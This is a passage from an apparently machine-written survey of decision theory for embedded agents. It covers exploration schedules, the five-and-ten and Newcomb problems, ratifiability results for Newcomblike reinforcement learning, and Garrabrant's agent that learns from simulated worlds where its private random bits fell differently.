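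To fix this, the agent explores enough on every set of days that a trader could pick out. Only efficiently computable sets count, because only efficient traders take part in the market. The designer gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), and the weights sum to 1. Each set X that contains today adds p(X)/k to the probability of exploring, where today is the kth day in X. If the powers of 2, counting from 2 itself, have a weight of 1/100, the agent explores on day 1,048,576 with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000, rather than about 1 in a million. The exploration probabilities on each set still sum to infinity, and the probability of exploring on day n still goes to zero as n grows.

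*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) raised a problem with the obvious proof that this works. In that proof, if the agent explored only finitely often on some set of days, a trader could make unlimited money by selling shares in "the agent explores today" on those days, so the market would not be a logical inductor. This assumes that the trader soon learns whether the agent explored. If the result takes very long to arrive, a trader who sells every day may run up unlimited debts in the meantime, while a trader who waits for each result before selling again sells so rarely that its total profit stays finite.

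The post's author later added a note saying this is not really an issue. It is enough to assume that the agent always finds out, within some efficiently computable delay, whether it explored. There is then a subsequence of days with good feedback on which the agent explores infinitely often.

As *Density Zero Exploration* notes, none of this makes exploration safe when actions have lasting consequences. The agent must never take an action that destroys all value forever, but under the first requirement it must take that action infinitely often. If the agent with the off switch explores with probability 1/n, its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is about 1.8%, and of surviving a million about 0.06%. Any schedule of independent exploration whose probabilities sum to infinity eventually shuts the agent off with probability 1.

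### Exploring when it is worth it

*Musings on Exploration* argues for dropping forced exploration. An agent should try something unfamiliar when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by trying, and doesn't expect a trap. AIXI already behaves this way because it adds up rewards over its whole lifetime, including the later benefits of learning something now.

Suppose an agent earns $5 a day from a familiar option and has 100 days left after today. It thinks an unfamiliar option has a 10% chance of paying $10 a day and otherwise pays nothing. Trying the unfamiliar option today has a 90% chance of losing $5 and a 10% chance of gaining $5 today and on each of the following 100 days. The expected gain is 0.1 × $505 − 0.9 × $5 = $46, so the agent tries it. On the last day, trying it would lose $4 on average, so the agent doesn't. If, with 100 days left after today, the agent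 also thought there was a 20% chance that the option would switch it off, which would lose it $505, the expected gain would fall to about −$54 and the agent wouldn't try the option.

This behavior is sensible if the 20% is sensible. But if the option is harmless and pays $10, the agent will never learn that. Its belief is a spurious counterfactual, and it persists for the same reason as the one about the $10 bill. *Musings on Exploration* cites an extreme example, a result by Leike and Hutter about AIXI. AIXI weights its hypotheses by their length in a chosen programming language. For some languages, it gives a high weight to a world in which it goes to hell if it ever departs from some fixed sequence of actions, so it follows that sequence forever.

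According to the post, such cases should be rare once an agent knows something about the world. A law of physics that applies only when the agent presses a certain button takes extra bits to describe, so it gets a low weight. Most real traps also leave evidence elsewhere. For example, someone can learn what a nuclear arsenal does from small tests in uninhabited areas.

A commenter thought this was too optimistic, because an agent's hypotheses include some simple ones that predict well until a critical moment and then fail, and no earlier evidence can expose them. The commenter also pointed out that what counts as a trap depends on how one represents uncertainty. If action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and B with probability 50%, and each otherwise leads to hell, then A is the better choice. If one instead says that there are several deterministic worlds and the agent doesn't know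 which one it is in, the same choice is a trap, because the agent can't find out without risking hell. On this view, no designer can promise an agent that avoids all traps, so the realistic aim is an agent that does as well as possible according to its designers' beliefs.

Exploring only for information also takes a lot of computation. The same commenter suspects that finding the best plan is intractable even in simple classes of environment where a cruder method runs quickly. The cruder method picks a hypothesis at random, according to how likely it is, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Agents built on logical inductors face a more basic obstacle. The usual set-up scores each day separately, so it can't represent an action that ruins all later days, or the value of avoiding one.

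Another approach, *delegative* learning, takes the risk out of early learning by having the agent hand the choice to a human adviser whenever it suspects an irreversible trap. The adviser's choices show the agent which suspicions are unfounded, and it can eventually learn to act better than the adviser. This handles the perverse-language case as long as the adviser knows that the forbidden actions are harmless. But the agent's counterfactuals are then only as good as the adviser's, at least for actions the agent never tries by itself.

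An agent that could delete its exploration step might not keep it. AIXI's own beliefs imply that its usual policy does better than the same policy with random exploration added. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that any agent with such a step will remove it as the agent matures, in which case exploration would not be reflectively stable. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that understood why it explores might see that removing the step would also remove its ability to reason about the actions it doesn't take. Nobody has proved either claim for agents that reason with probabilities.

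### Acting at random and acting on purpose

Garrabrant sees a larger problem, which would remain even if every action were reversible and exploration barely reduced the agent's performance. An exploring agent can take an action because it looked best or because the exploration step came up. The two cases may take different amounts of computing time and, more importantly, others may find one easier to predict.

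Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals as an exploratory action, it may go very well, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may see no point in punishing a one-off theft. So stealing looks like a good action in the data from exploration. But if the agent adopts stealing as its normal behaviour, the interviewer can tell and doesn't hire it.

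Garrabrant's version of this changes the payoff in the five-and-ten problem. The agent still keeps the bill it takes, but it also gets a much larger reward for being *predicted* to take the 5. The prediction is the probability p that the agent's own logical inductor assigns to "the agent takes the 5". If the reward is $100, for example, the total payoff is the bill plus $100 × p. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same information as the agent.

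| Predicted probability of taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | $104.50 | $109.50 |
| 50% | $55.00 | $60.00 |
| 0.5% | $5.50 | $10.50 |

Taking the 10 pays $5 more in every row. The predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so p is the same whether the agent explores into the 5 or into the 10. Suppose the agent starts out taking the 5 almost every day. It occasionally explores into the 10 and gets $5 more each time, so it starts taking the 10 on ordinary days as well. As the inductor learns this, p falls, and so does the reward. But the agent always compares two actions in the same row, where the 10 still pays more. It ends up in the bottom row with an average of about $10.50 a day, while an agent that reliably took the 5 would get $105.

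All of the agent's data are accurate here, and it has correctly learned what happens if it takes the 5 *unexpectedly*. But it needed to know what happens if it is the kind of agent that takes the 5, and it has no observations of that from the bottom row.

If the predictor could foresee the exploration too, then taking the 5 while exploring would pay $105 and taking the 10 would pay $10, so the agent would learn to take the 5. Exploration therefore gives the right answer when the environment can predict the agent's exploration, and also when it doesn't predict the agent at all. It goes wrong when the environment can predict the agent's habits but not its exploration.

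Two agents of similar ability are in this position with each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3. Suppose the agent's opponent tries to imitate it, and the agent starts by cooperating. When the agent defects while exploring, the opponent doesn't predict it and still cooperates, so the agent gets $3 and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with $1. The agent still regards the opponent's choice as independent of its own.

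Someone who favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem could defend the exploring agent, since it always takes the action that pays more given the prediction. But the agent would give up $5 a day to have the inductor predict the 5, and it would bind itself in advance if it could. This is the same failure of reflective stability that CDT shows in Newcomb's problem.

### Exploring predictably

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) suggests that the agent may need to explore in a way others can foresee, because otherwise it only sees what happens when it acts unexpectedly. Foreseeable exploration gives it the comparison it was missing, between what it gets from each action when that action is expected. On a day when everyone can tell that the agent will take the 5, p is close to 1 and the agent gets about $105, while on a day when everyone can tell that it will take the 10, it gets about $10.

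The post raises two problems with this. If the inductor can predict the exploration, so can the agent. The action it isn't going to take then has probability near zero again, and the expectation conditional on that action may be nonsense. Predictable actions also mislead the agent in games. An agent that predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives its opponent a reason to defect, so the agent learns that cooperating is bad.

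For the second problem, the post proposes exploring over policies instead of single actions. Its example of a policy is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. Suppose that the other player cooperates with probability q and NicerBot with probability r. With the payoffs above, the other player expects

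1 + 2r − q

dollars. If r stays put, cooperating just costs the other player money. But NicerBot sets r a little above q, so each extra point of q raises r by a point as well, and the other player's payoff rises with q. A player who can see this should cooperate. The agent then finds out, on the days when it predictably explores into being NicerBot, that being NicerBot pays.

The post acknowledges problems with this account. Agents that learn from ordinary, unpredictable exploration would defect against NicerBot, because NicerBot can't foresee their random changes to q, and so r does stay fixed when they explore. A cleverer opponent might also defect until the agent explores an even more generous policy. It can train the agent by choosing when to cooperate.

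The proposed solution to the first problem splits the decision into two stages. The agent first runs its inductor for a short time and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy, with ordinary epsilon-exploration. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the policy to turn the later beliefs into an action. The early inductor can't predict the exploration, which keeps its conditional expectations well behaved, but other agents that have thought for longer can.

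The early inductor has to choose well while knowing little, and early enough for other agents to predict its choice. The post's author says that the agent should decide as early as it sensibly can, but that it isn't clear what "sensibly" means. There are also far too many functions from later beliefs to actions for an early inductor to consider, so somebody has to supply a short list of policies. The author calls the result a "hackish" version of updatelessness.

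One commenter on the post pointed out that an agent that makes itself unpredictable cuts its connections with everything that might predict it, including some useful connections. It wants to be predictable to its partner in a prisoner's dilemma, but not to an opponent who wins by guessing its move. To learn which connections to keep, the agent would need good counterfactuals.

### Where value-learning agents end up

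The same gap between random and deliberate action also appears in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the experiment may well favour careful driving. If the manufacturer then sells thousands of careful cars, people learn that these cars always give way, and cut in front of them. Drivers have reportedly done this to real autonomous vehicles.

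Bell and colleagues model such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action. Here a policy includes the probabilities with which the agent picks each action. Their agents keep a running estimate, the *Q-value*, of how much reward each action brings in each state. When there is only one state and the agent cares only about the immediate reward, the update after taking action a and receiving reward r is

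Q(a) ← (1 − α)·Q(a) + α·r,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest Q-value except when it explores. A *softmax* agent gives every action some probability and favours those with higher Q-values, more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. In the main results, the exploration or the temperature shrinks to zero over time.

The central theorem limits which policies such an agent can converge to. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. If the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value with a probability that approaches 1, and its Q-values become accurate if its policy converges, then any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable. If some other action were better under the policy, that action's Q-value would eventually be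 higher and the agent would move away from the policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, where x is the probability that the agent takes one box. The opaque box holds 10 if full, and the transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5, so two-boxing earns 5 more whatever x is. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore always to take both boxes, which earns 5. Always taking one box earns 10 and is the best policy available, but an agent that meets the theorem's conditions can't converge to it. This matches Garrabrant's result, but it comes with a proof and applies to a very different kind of learner.

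The theorem requires the agent to keep exploring, because exploration keeps the Q-values of rejected actions accurate. Without endless exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the limit is *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions the agent still takes have equal expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same action trivially meets this condition. An agent that stops exploring early could therefore keep one-boxing, which continued exploration would rule out. But it could also get stuck taking the $5 bill in the original five-and-ten problem, because it would no longer do the exploration that corrects false beliefs about the bill.

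Some agents never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts the agent will be. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and 0 otherwise. Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its random choice, so the best policy is to pick each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. This is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. An ε-greedy agent always strongly favours one city, so it can't converge to an even split and therefore can't converge at all. It heads for one city until the other looks better, then switches. While it strongly favours either city, it earns close to nothing.

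Softmax agents can mix evenly, and they do better. Bell and colleagues ran them on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But in the three-action Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and a softmax agent that gets close to it tends to move away again as it learns. Bell and colleagues prove that on this problem a broad class of agents, including softmax agents whose temperature goes to zero, almost surely never converges.

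An agent that keeps switching might still take each action a stable fraction of the time. For single-state problems, Bell and colleagues show that if it does, all the actions with a positive long-run share must be equally rewarding when the agent takes them consistently. If there is more than one such action, each must also have an alternative that looks at least as good while the agent is taking it, or the agent would never switch. The fractions may also fail to settle. The suspected example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probabilities as the agent, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. In five simulated runs, ε-greedy agents moved from one move to another in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that this continues forever.

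They don't conclude that value learning is useless. Most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on its actions, and only a little on its policy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value learners find the best strategy, which is to choose each move with equal probability. Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the two-boxing agent made a mistake. Newcomb's problem has remained a test case for learners. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that CDT and EDT agents both misrepresent its causal structure.

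An agent could avoid the two-boxing result by learning the value of each *policy* instead of each action. It would then compare the 10 that a committed one-boxer earns with the 5 that a committed two-boxer earns. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the policy with the highest conditional expectation among those they consider. They also mention methods that estimate a policy's value from its description, but say it is unclear how practical these are.

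Trying out policies isn't always enough either, because an environment can respond to more than the agent's current policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that can run copies of the agent in any hypothetical situation. One trains a fresh copy on the agent's actual history, with every reward changed to zero, to determine what the agent would have done if it had never received a reward. Such an environment can base its rewards on how the agent learns, which stays the same however often the agent explores.

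## Worlds in which the random bits fell differently

An agent that explores must take a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, Garrabrant described an agent that will probably never explore but learns from possible worlds in which it does. He was replying to the commenter Gurkenglas, who had suggested that a tiny grain of uncertainty would solve the five-and-ten problem.

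Garrabrant's agent needs *private randomness*, meaning random bits that affect the world only through the agent's action. It also needs to be able to simulate worlds in which those bits came out differently. Suppose the bits have a 1% chance of coming out as "explore", in which case they also pick an action at random whenever the agent has to choose. The agent then does the following:

1. It draws its bits once, before its first decision.
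2. At each decision, it simulates worlds in which the bits came out as "explore" and picked the first action, and sees what it gets there. It does the same for every other action.
3. If its real bits did not come out as "explore", it takes the action that did best in the simulations.
4. If they did, it takes whichever action the bits pick.

Step 4 is necessary even though the simulations have already shown which action is best. Without it, the agent would be certain never to take the worse action, and the simulated worlds would no longer be ones that could have happened. Gurkenglas added that an agent that finds itself exploring might conclude that it is inside a simulation. It should keep exploring anyway, so that the agent running the simulation gets its answer.

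Drawing once instead of at every decision makes exploration much safer. If one of its actions is an off switch, an agent that explores in 1% of its decisions has a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. An agent that draws only once, with a 1% chance of exploring, has a 99% chance of never exploring. If its simulations correctly show what the switch does, it is at least 99% likely to survive exploration, however many decisions it makes. It also has simulated results for every action at every decision, whereas the first agent would try each action through exploration only about five times in 1,000 decisions.

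The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a similar arrangement for *decision markets*, where people bet on what would follow from each possible decision. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog, gives the example of traders betting on what a company's share price will be if it keeps its chief executive and if it doesn't. If the company decides using information that the traders lack, each price partly reflects what the company must have known to make that decision, and the prices can favor the wrong decision. In a 2006 article, Hanson proposed rolling two dice and deciding by coin flip if both came up 1. The traders' prices for that case, which comes up once in 36 rolls, show what each decision would bring. Garrabrant's agent learns this from simulation instead of from traders' bets.

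### Why private bits give the causal answer

Medical trials use randomness for the same purpose. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines a substance whose users get a certain disease less often than other people. The substance may work, or its users may simply care more about their health and exercise more. A trial can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to take the substance or a placebo, because taking it in the trial is then no evidence that someone exercises.

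The agent's bits work like random assignment in a trial. As in the earlier formulas for EDT and CDT, let s be the hidden state of the world and e the outcome. Let "bits pick a" mean that the bits come out as "explore" and pick action a. Then

P(e | bits pick a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | bits pick a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s) = P(e | do(a))

The bits affect the outcome only through the action, so P(e | s, a) doesn't depend on them. They are also independent of the hidden state, so P(s | bits pick a) equals P(s). Together, these give the CDT formula. The agent still calculates a conditional expectation, as an EDT agent does, but it conditions on its bits rather than its action.

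Garrabrant therefore thinks that a true source of randomness lets an agent implement CDT. He points out that the agent can compare exploring into the 5 with exploring into the 10, like the two arms of a trial, and doesn't need to compare exploring with what it normally does. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that can't foresee the bits is equally likely to have filled the opaque box whichever choice the bits produce. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in the simulations, so the agent takes both.

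The philosophers Glymour and Meek had made much the same connection in 1994. *Conditioning and Intervening* argued that the dispute between EDT and CDT is about whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. The difference matters in practice too. *Decision Selection Bias* also suggests that a decision market could randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A commenter asked whether the bets wouldn't have to be conditional on the decision being random, since otherwise they would also cover the deliberate rejections.

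### Infinitely small probabilities

Gurkenglas wanted to avoid even a 1% chance of exploring, so this version of the agent explores with probability ε, a surreal number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. An event with probability ε never happens, but the agent can condition on it without dividing by zero.

The agent chooses a probability p of taking the $10, which can be anything from ε to 1 − ε. It looks for a proof that its payoff is some particular linear function of p, and then picks the best p. In the five-and-ten problem, the correct function is 5(1 − p) + 10p. Suppose that the agent instead found a proof of the spurious function 5(1 − p), on which the $10 is worth nothing. It would choose p = ε. The spurious function predicts a payoff of

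5(1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε,

but the agent would get

5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε.

The spurious claim would therefore be false. In the original problem, the claim was true because the agent avoided the $10, and this allowed Löb's theorem to apply. Here the agent never avoids the $10 completely, so that argument fails.

Garrabrant responded that the original suggestion amounted to a grain of exploration, not of uncertainty. An agent that merely *believed* it might take the $10, with no chance of doing so, would have a belief it couldn't justify. Gurkenglas later described an implementation that comes close to such an agent. The agent checks a bit before it acts and treats the bit as having an ε chance of flipping, although the bit is constant. If the agent considered deleting this check, it would see that the check never changes anything, but also that its counterfactual reasoning would crash without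 it, which would give it a reason to keep the check. But the agent would also have to avoid using the proof, available from its own source code, that the bit never flips.

The disagreement then moved to whether an agent's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities with which it acts. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies against Omega, a predictor that knows the probability p that the agent will pick heads but not how its random choice will come out. The agent wins 1 if both pick the same side and 0 otherwise. Omega picks heads if p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise, so the agent's expected payoff is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is 0 if the agent always picks the same side and 1/2 if it picks each side half the time. An agent that interpolated linearly between the payoffs at p = 0 and p = 1 would conclude that every p is worth 0.

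Gurkenglas replied that "pick heads with probability p" should count as a separate action for every p, because Omega can't foresee the random choice. The payoff is then linear in the probabilities the agent gives to these actions, and the agent correctly settles on p = 1/2. Garrabrant agreed that this is how one should think about the game, but objected that the agent had assumed linearity without observing it. To know whether it may interpolate linearly between heads and tails, as it may between the $5 and the $10, the agent has to know whether its choice of p affects Omega's prediction, which is already a question about counterfactuals.

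He also asked what a proof of linearity would mean. Suppose the agent proves that p is 1/2 and that its payoff is 7.5. The correct function, 5(1 − p) + 10p, gives 7.5 at p = 1/2, but so do the constant function 7.5 and the function 10(1 − p) + 5p, which ranks the bills in the wrong order. To tell these functions apart, the agent needs to know its payoff at some p that it doesn't choose.

Garrabrant's example of identical twins, who get nothing unless they take the same bill, has the same ambiguity. Gurkenglas calculated that if each twin takes the 10 with probability 1 − ε, each can expect 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is close to 10 when ε is small. This assumes that both twins have the same probability p of taking the 10, so the expected payoff is 10p² + 5(1 − p)². That payoff is not linear in p. At p = 1/2 it is 3.75, while a straight line between the endpoints would give 7.5. If the other twin's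 probability is instead fixed at q, the payoff is linear in p, and taking the 5 is better whenever q is below 1/3. This second calculation applies when twins with separate private bits explore, because one twin's exploration doesn't change what the other does. If both start out taking the 5, taking it does better in their simulations, so they keep taking it.

### When the inference is valid

What the agent sees in its simulations is a reliable guide to its deliberate actions if four conditions hold:

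- The bits reach the rest of the world only through the agent's action.
- The simulation is accurate enough, even though the agent is smaller than the world.
- An action has the same effects when the agent chooses it deliberately as when the bits pick it.
- What happens in one possible world does not depend on what the agent does in another. This is the *no-interference condition*.

Garrabrant raises all of these in the exchange except the accuracy of the simulation, which he grants the agent.

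### Keeping the bits private

Troll Bridge shows what can go wrong when something in the environment reacts to the bits themselves. The agent can stay on its side of a bridge, which is worth 0.5, or cross, which is worth 1. A troll blows up the bridge, making the crossing worth 0, exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring. Crossing on purpose is safe, but every simulated crossing ends in an explosion, so the agent stays.

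*Musings on Exploration* calls this problem unfair because the troll sabotages the randomised trials an agent needs to learn about causes. The post describes similar trolls for most standard methods of exploration. It suggests that even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought of trying something unusual to see what happens. This is a good reason not to blame the agent's design for failing on Troll Bridge, but it doesn't help an agent that has to know whether its own random bits are private. An embedded agent stores those bits in hardware that is part of the world, where something else may be able to read them.

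The agent may not have any suitable bits. Schwarz points out that a robot still faces decisions even if earlier causes fully determine what it does. Such a robot could use a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation whose results look random. But a world in which that calculation gave a different result is logically impossible, so simulating that world is counterpossible reasoning again.

Even truly random bits can mislead an agent that doesn't know their chances. Schwarz explains this with an example, developing an argument of the philosopher Reuben Stern's. Adapted to the two bills, it concerns an agent that gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, the bits have a 90% chance of picking the 10, and there is also a 90% chance that the agent will get an unrelated prize. On the other, both chances are 10%. The bits and the prize are independent on either hypothesis. But if the bits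 pick the 10, the agent becomes 90% confident in the first hypothesis, and its probability of getting the prize rises from 0.5 to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If they pick the 5, it falls to 0.18. The agent would give the 10 credit for a prize that neither bill affects.

One repair is to calculate each action's value separately under each hypothesis, then average the results using the agent's original credences. Schwarz notes that this is essentially the older causal decision theory of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, which doesn't need interventions. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, keeps the interventions but requires that the chances favour none of the agent's options, so that the choice gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Garrabrant's agent can meet this requirement if its random bits select the 5 or the 10 with equal probability and it compares only those two cases.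 If it compared exploring with not exploring while unsure how often it explores, the false correlation could return.

Stern also discusses an agent that already has evidence about its action's result. In the example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition with a much worse outlook. Given what the oracle said, the condition is less likely if she smokes than if she doesn't, even if a coin decides whether she smokes. Conditioning on the coin would therefore make smoking look good for the baby. An agent would make the same mistake if it kept only the simulated worlds that matched such a forecast.

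### Simulating a world that contains the simulator

A simulation can only show the agent what its own model implies. Suppose the model assigns a 50% chance that a certain button switches the agent off. About half of the simulated presses will switch it off, however many simulations the agent runs, whereas pressing the real button once would settle the question. So simulated exploration can't replace real exploration for learning facts about the environment. It is useful to an agent that already has a good model of its surroundings but can't derive sensible predictions from it about actions the agent doesn't take.

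Another commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, Davidmanheim, observed that people do this well with only a simplified model of themselves. Someone with a report due in the morning can imagine how tired they would be if they went to bed at different times. They don't consider staying up all night and then driving to hand it in, because they have heard what happens to exhausted drivers. An artificial agent doesn't start with this kind of experience, and if it is the only one of its kind, it can't learn from the mistakes of others like it.

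A decision market pays experts for predictions, which makes real exploration necessary again. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, cancels all bets on solar, and pays the expert nothing for the correction. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert can expect a positive reward for improving the solar forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance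 of being taken.

A 1% chance of exploring is enough to satisfy this rule, but it makes the incentives weak. An action that the bits pick with probability 0.5% needs payments 200 times as large to give the same expected reward as a certain one. If ε is infinitely small, no finite payment is enough. The rich trader in Garrabrant's market is also fairly safe from an agent with a single 1% draw, because the market refunds every bet on the results of exploring in the 99% of cases where the agent never explores.

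The simulated world also has to contain the agent. Exploration makes this a little easier, because the bits determine the simulated agent's action, so the simulation doesn't have to compute what the agent would have decided. But if the world includes a predictor, the simulation has to get the prediction right. The prediction depends on how the agent normally decides, which is by running simulations, so an exact simulation would have to contain itself. The agent could simulate a simpler version of itself instead, though this would be less accurate.

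A deeper worry is where the simulator comes from, since it has to accept any value of the bits and return what would follow, just as Alexei's video game accepts any button press. Garrabrant says that a designer who gives the agent private bits, and promises that they change nothing else, has built a causal counterfactual and given the agent access to it. The agent has not itself worked out how to separate its action from the rest of the world.

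### Acting on the bits and acting on purpose

Nobody else can predict an action picked by the random bits, and a more accurate simulation will reproduce that unpredictability. An agent that would earn a large reward if it were predicted to take the 5 will therefore learn to take the 10 and miss the reward, just like an agent that really explores.

The difference in computing time that *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* mentions can matter too. If somebody removes the $10 after one second, an agent that follows its bits can get it, but one that first runs an hour of simulations can't. A designer could solve this by making the exploring agent run the same simulations before following its bits. Making the bits predictable as well would create other problems. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* points out that an agent that explores predictably into single actions doesn't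 learn when it would do better to randomise. In matching pennies against Omega, it would lose whether it played heads or tails, and learn nothing about the even mixture.

Schwarz objects that a random event isn't the agent's own choice. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes make the person take one box. The fluctuations break the correlation with the prediction, so they count as interventions in the technical sense, but the person has no control over them. Learning what happens when they occur doesn't seem to tell the person whether to *decide* to take one box. Garrabrant's agent works normally when it follows its bits, unlike the agent that turns right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, but it has no more control over the bits than the person has over the fluctuations.

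Someone who favours taking both boxes can treat this objection as a point in the procedure's favour. Stern sets out an argument that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the situation, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, a person facing Newcomb's predictor should be fairly sure that they aren't making a genuine choice, but should choose as if they were. The worlds where the bits pick the action would then be the right ones to learn from. But the agent applies what it learns there to the other 99% of cases, where its program determines its action and a predictor that has read the program can foresee it.

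### Keeping the worlds apart

The no-interference condition resembles an assumption in causal inference that one participant's result doesn't depend on which treatment the others receive. A vaccine trial violates that assumption if vaccinated participants protect the rest from infection. The analogy is limited because the participants in a trial all exist and can infect each other, whereas only one of the agent's possible worlds is real. Another world can matter only if something in the real one works out what the agent would have done there and responds to it. When Gurkenglas asked why the environment shouldn't be learning too, Garrabrant replied that it might then reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another. The agent could then no longer decide what to do just by asking which world is best.

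## When the environment also depends on the other worlds

In one sentence in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, Garrabrant objected that it is "not very embedded" to assume that the environment doesn't learn from other possible worlds too. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that learns from other possible worlds can rely on the answers only under the no-interference condition.
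2. An embedded agent shares its environment with other things that can compute. If the agent can simulate the worlds in which its random bits fell differently, they may be able to do so too.
3. Whoever runs such a simulation can reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another.
4. The action that does best in the simulated worlds may therefore not be the best action.

### A fine in another world

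Suppose an agent's private bits have a 1% chance of coming out as "explore". If they do, the agent chooses between L, which pays 5, and R, which pays 10. (In Garrabrant's design the bits make this choice, but here the agent makes it, so that its choice can be right or wrong.) A predictor has a copy of the agent's program. In the ordinary world, where the bits did not come out as "explore", the predictor runs the copy with the bits set to "explore" and takes 100 from the agent if the copy chooses R.

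| Choice when exploring | Payoff in the exploring world (weight 0.01) | Fine in the ordinary world (weight 0.99) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 100 | −98.90 |
| L | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent that simulates the exploring world correctly but looks only at that world compares 10 with 5 and chooses R. On average, this choice gains 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and loses 0.99 × 100 = 99.

A much smaller fine would do the same. L is better on average whenever the fine is above 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.0505. If the agent explored with a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, a fine of about 0.0005 would be enough. This is awkward for Garrabrant's agent, because rare exploration protects it from off switches.

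An accurate simulation of the ordinary world would include the fine, but would show the same fine for every action the agent could take there. The agent would learn that it loses 100, but not why. To connect the fine with R, the agent would have to change what it does when exploring and then look at the ordinary world.

Letting the bits choose doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the predictor fines any agent whose exploration step can pick R. The agent could avoid the fine by removing R from that step, but then it would have no simulated worlds from which to learn about R.

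*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* includes a game with the same structure, called Tempting Button. On each turn, the agent has a 25% chance of seeing a button. If it sees one, it earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. If there is no button, the environment runs a copy of the agent to find out whether it would have pushed one. The agent loses 1 if the copy pushes and earns 1 if it doesn't. Always pushing averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and never pushing averages +0.5, even though pushing earns more whenever the button is there. Of four standard learning algorithms that played 100,000 steps each, three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50. The best, PPO, averaged −0.24, which is what an agent would get by pushing about three-quarters of the time.

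### How well the argument holds up

Let π(w) be the action that the agent takes in world w, and P(w) the weight of that world. Under the no-interference condition, the payoff in w depends only on π(w), so the agent's average payoff is

Σ P(w) · u(w, π(w)).

Each term contains one action, so an agent that picks the best action in each world separately also gets the highest average. Without the condition, the payoff in w can depend on the whole of π, so an action that raises one term may lower another. The agent can still choose correctly by luck. If the predictor paid 100 for choosing R instead of taking 100 away, the agent would be right to choose R, but it could not learn this from its simulations of the exploring world.

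The other worlds can be simulated even when the agent's random bits are private. The predictor in the example never learns the real bits, because it sets the bits in its copy itself. It needs the agent's program, or a good model of it, and enough computing power to run it. Bell and colleagues point out that someone who can't read the agent's probabilities off its code can still estimate them by running the code many times. An agent that explores 1% of the time would explore in about one run in 100.

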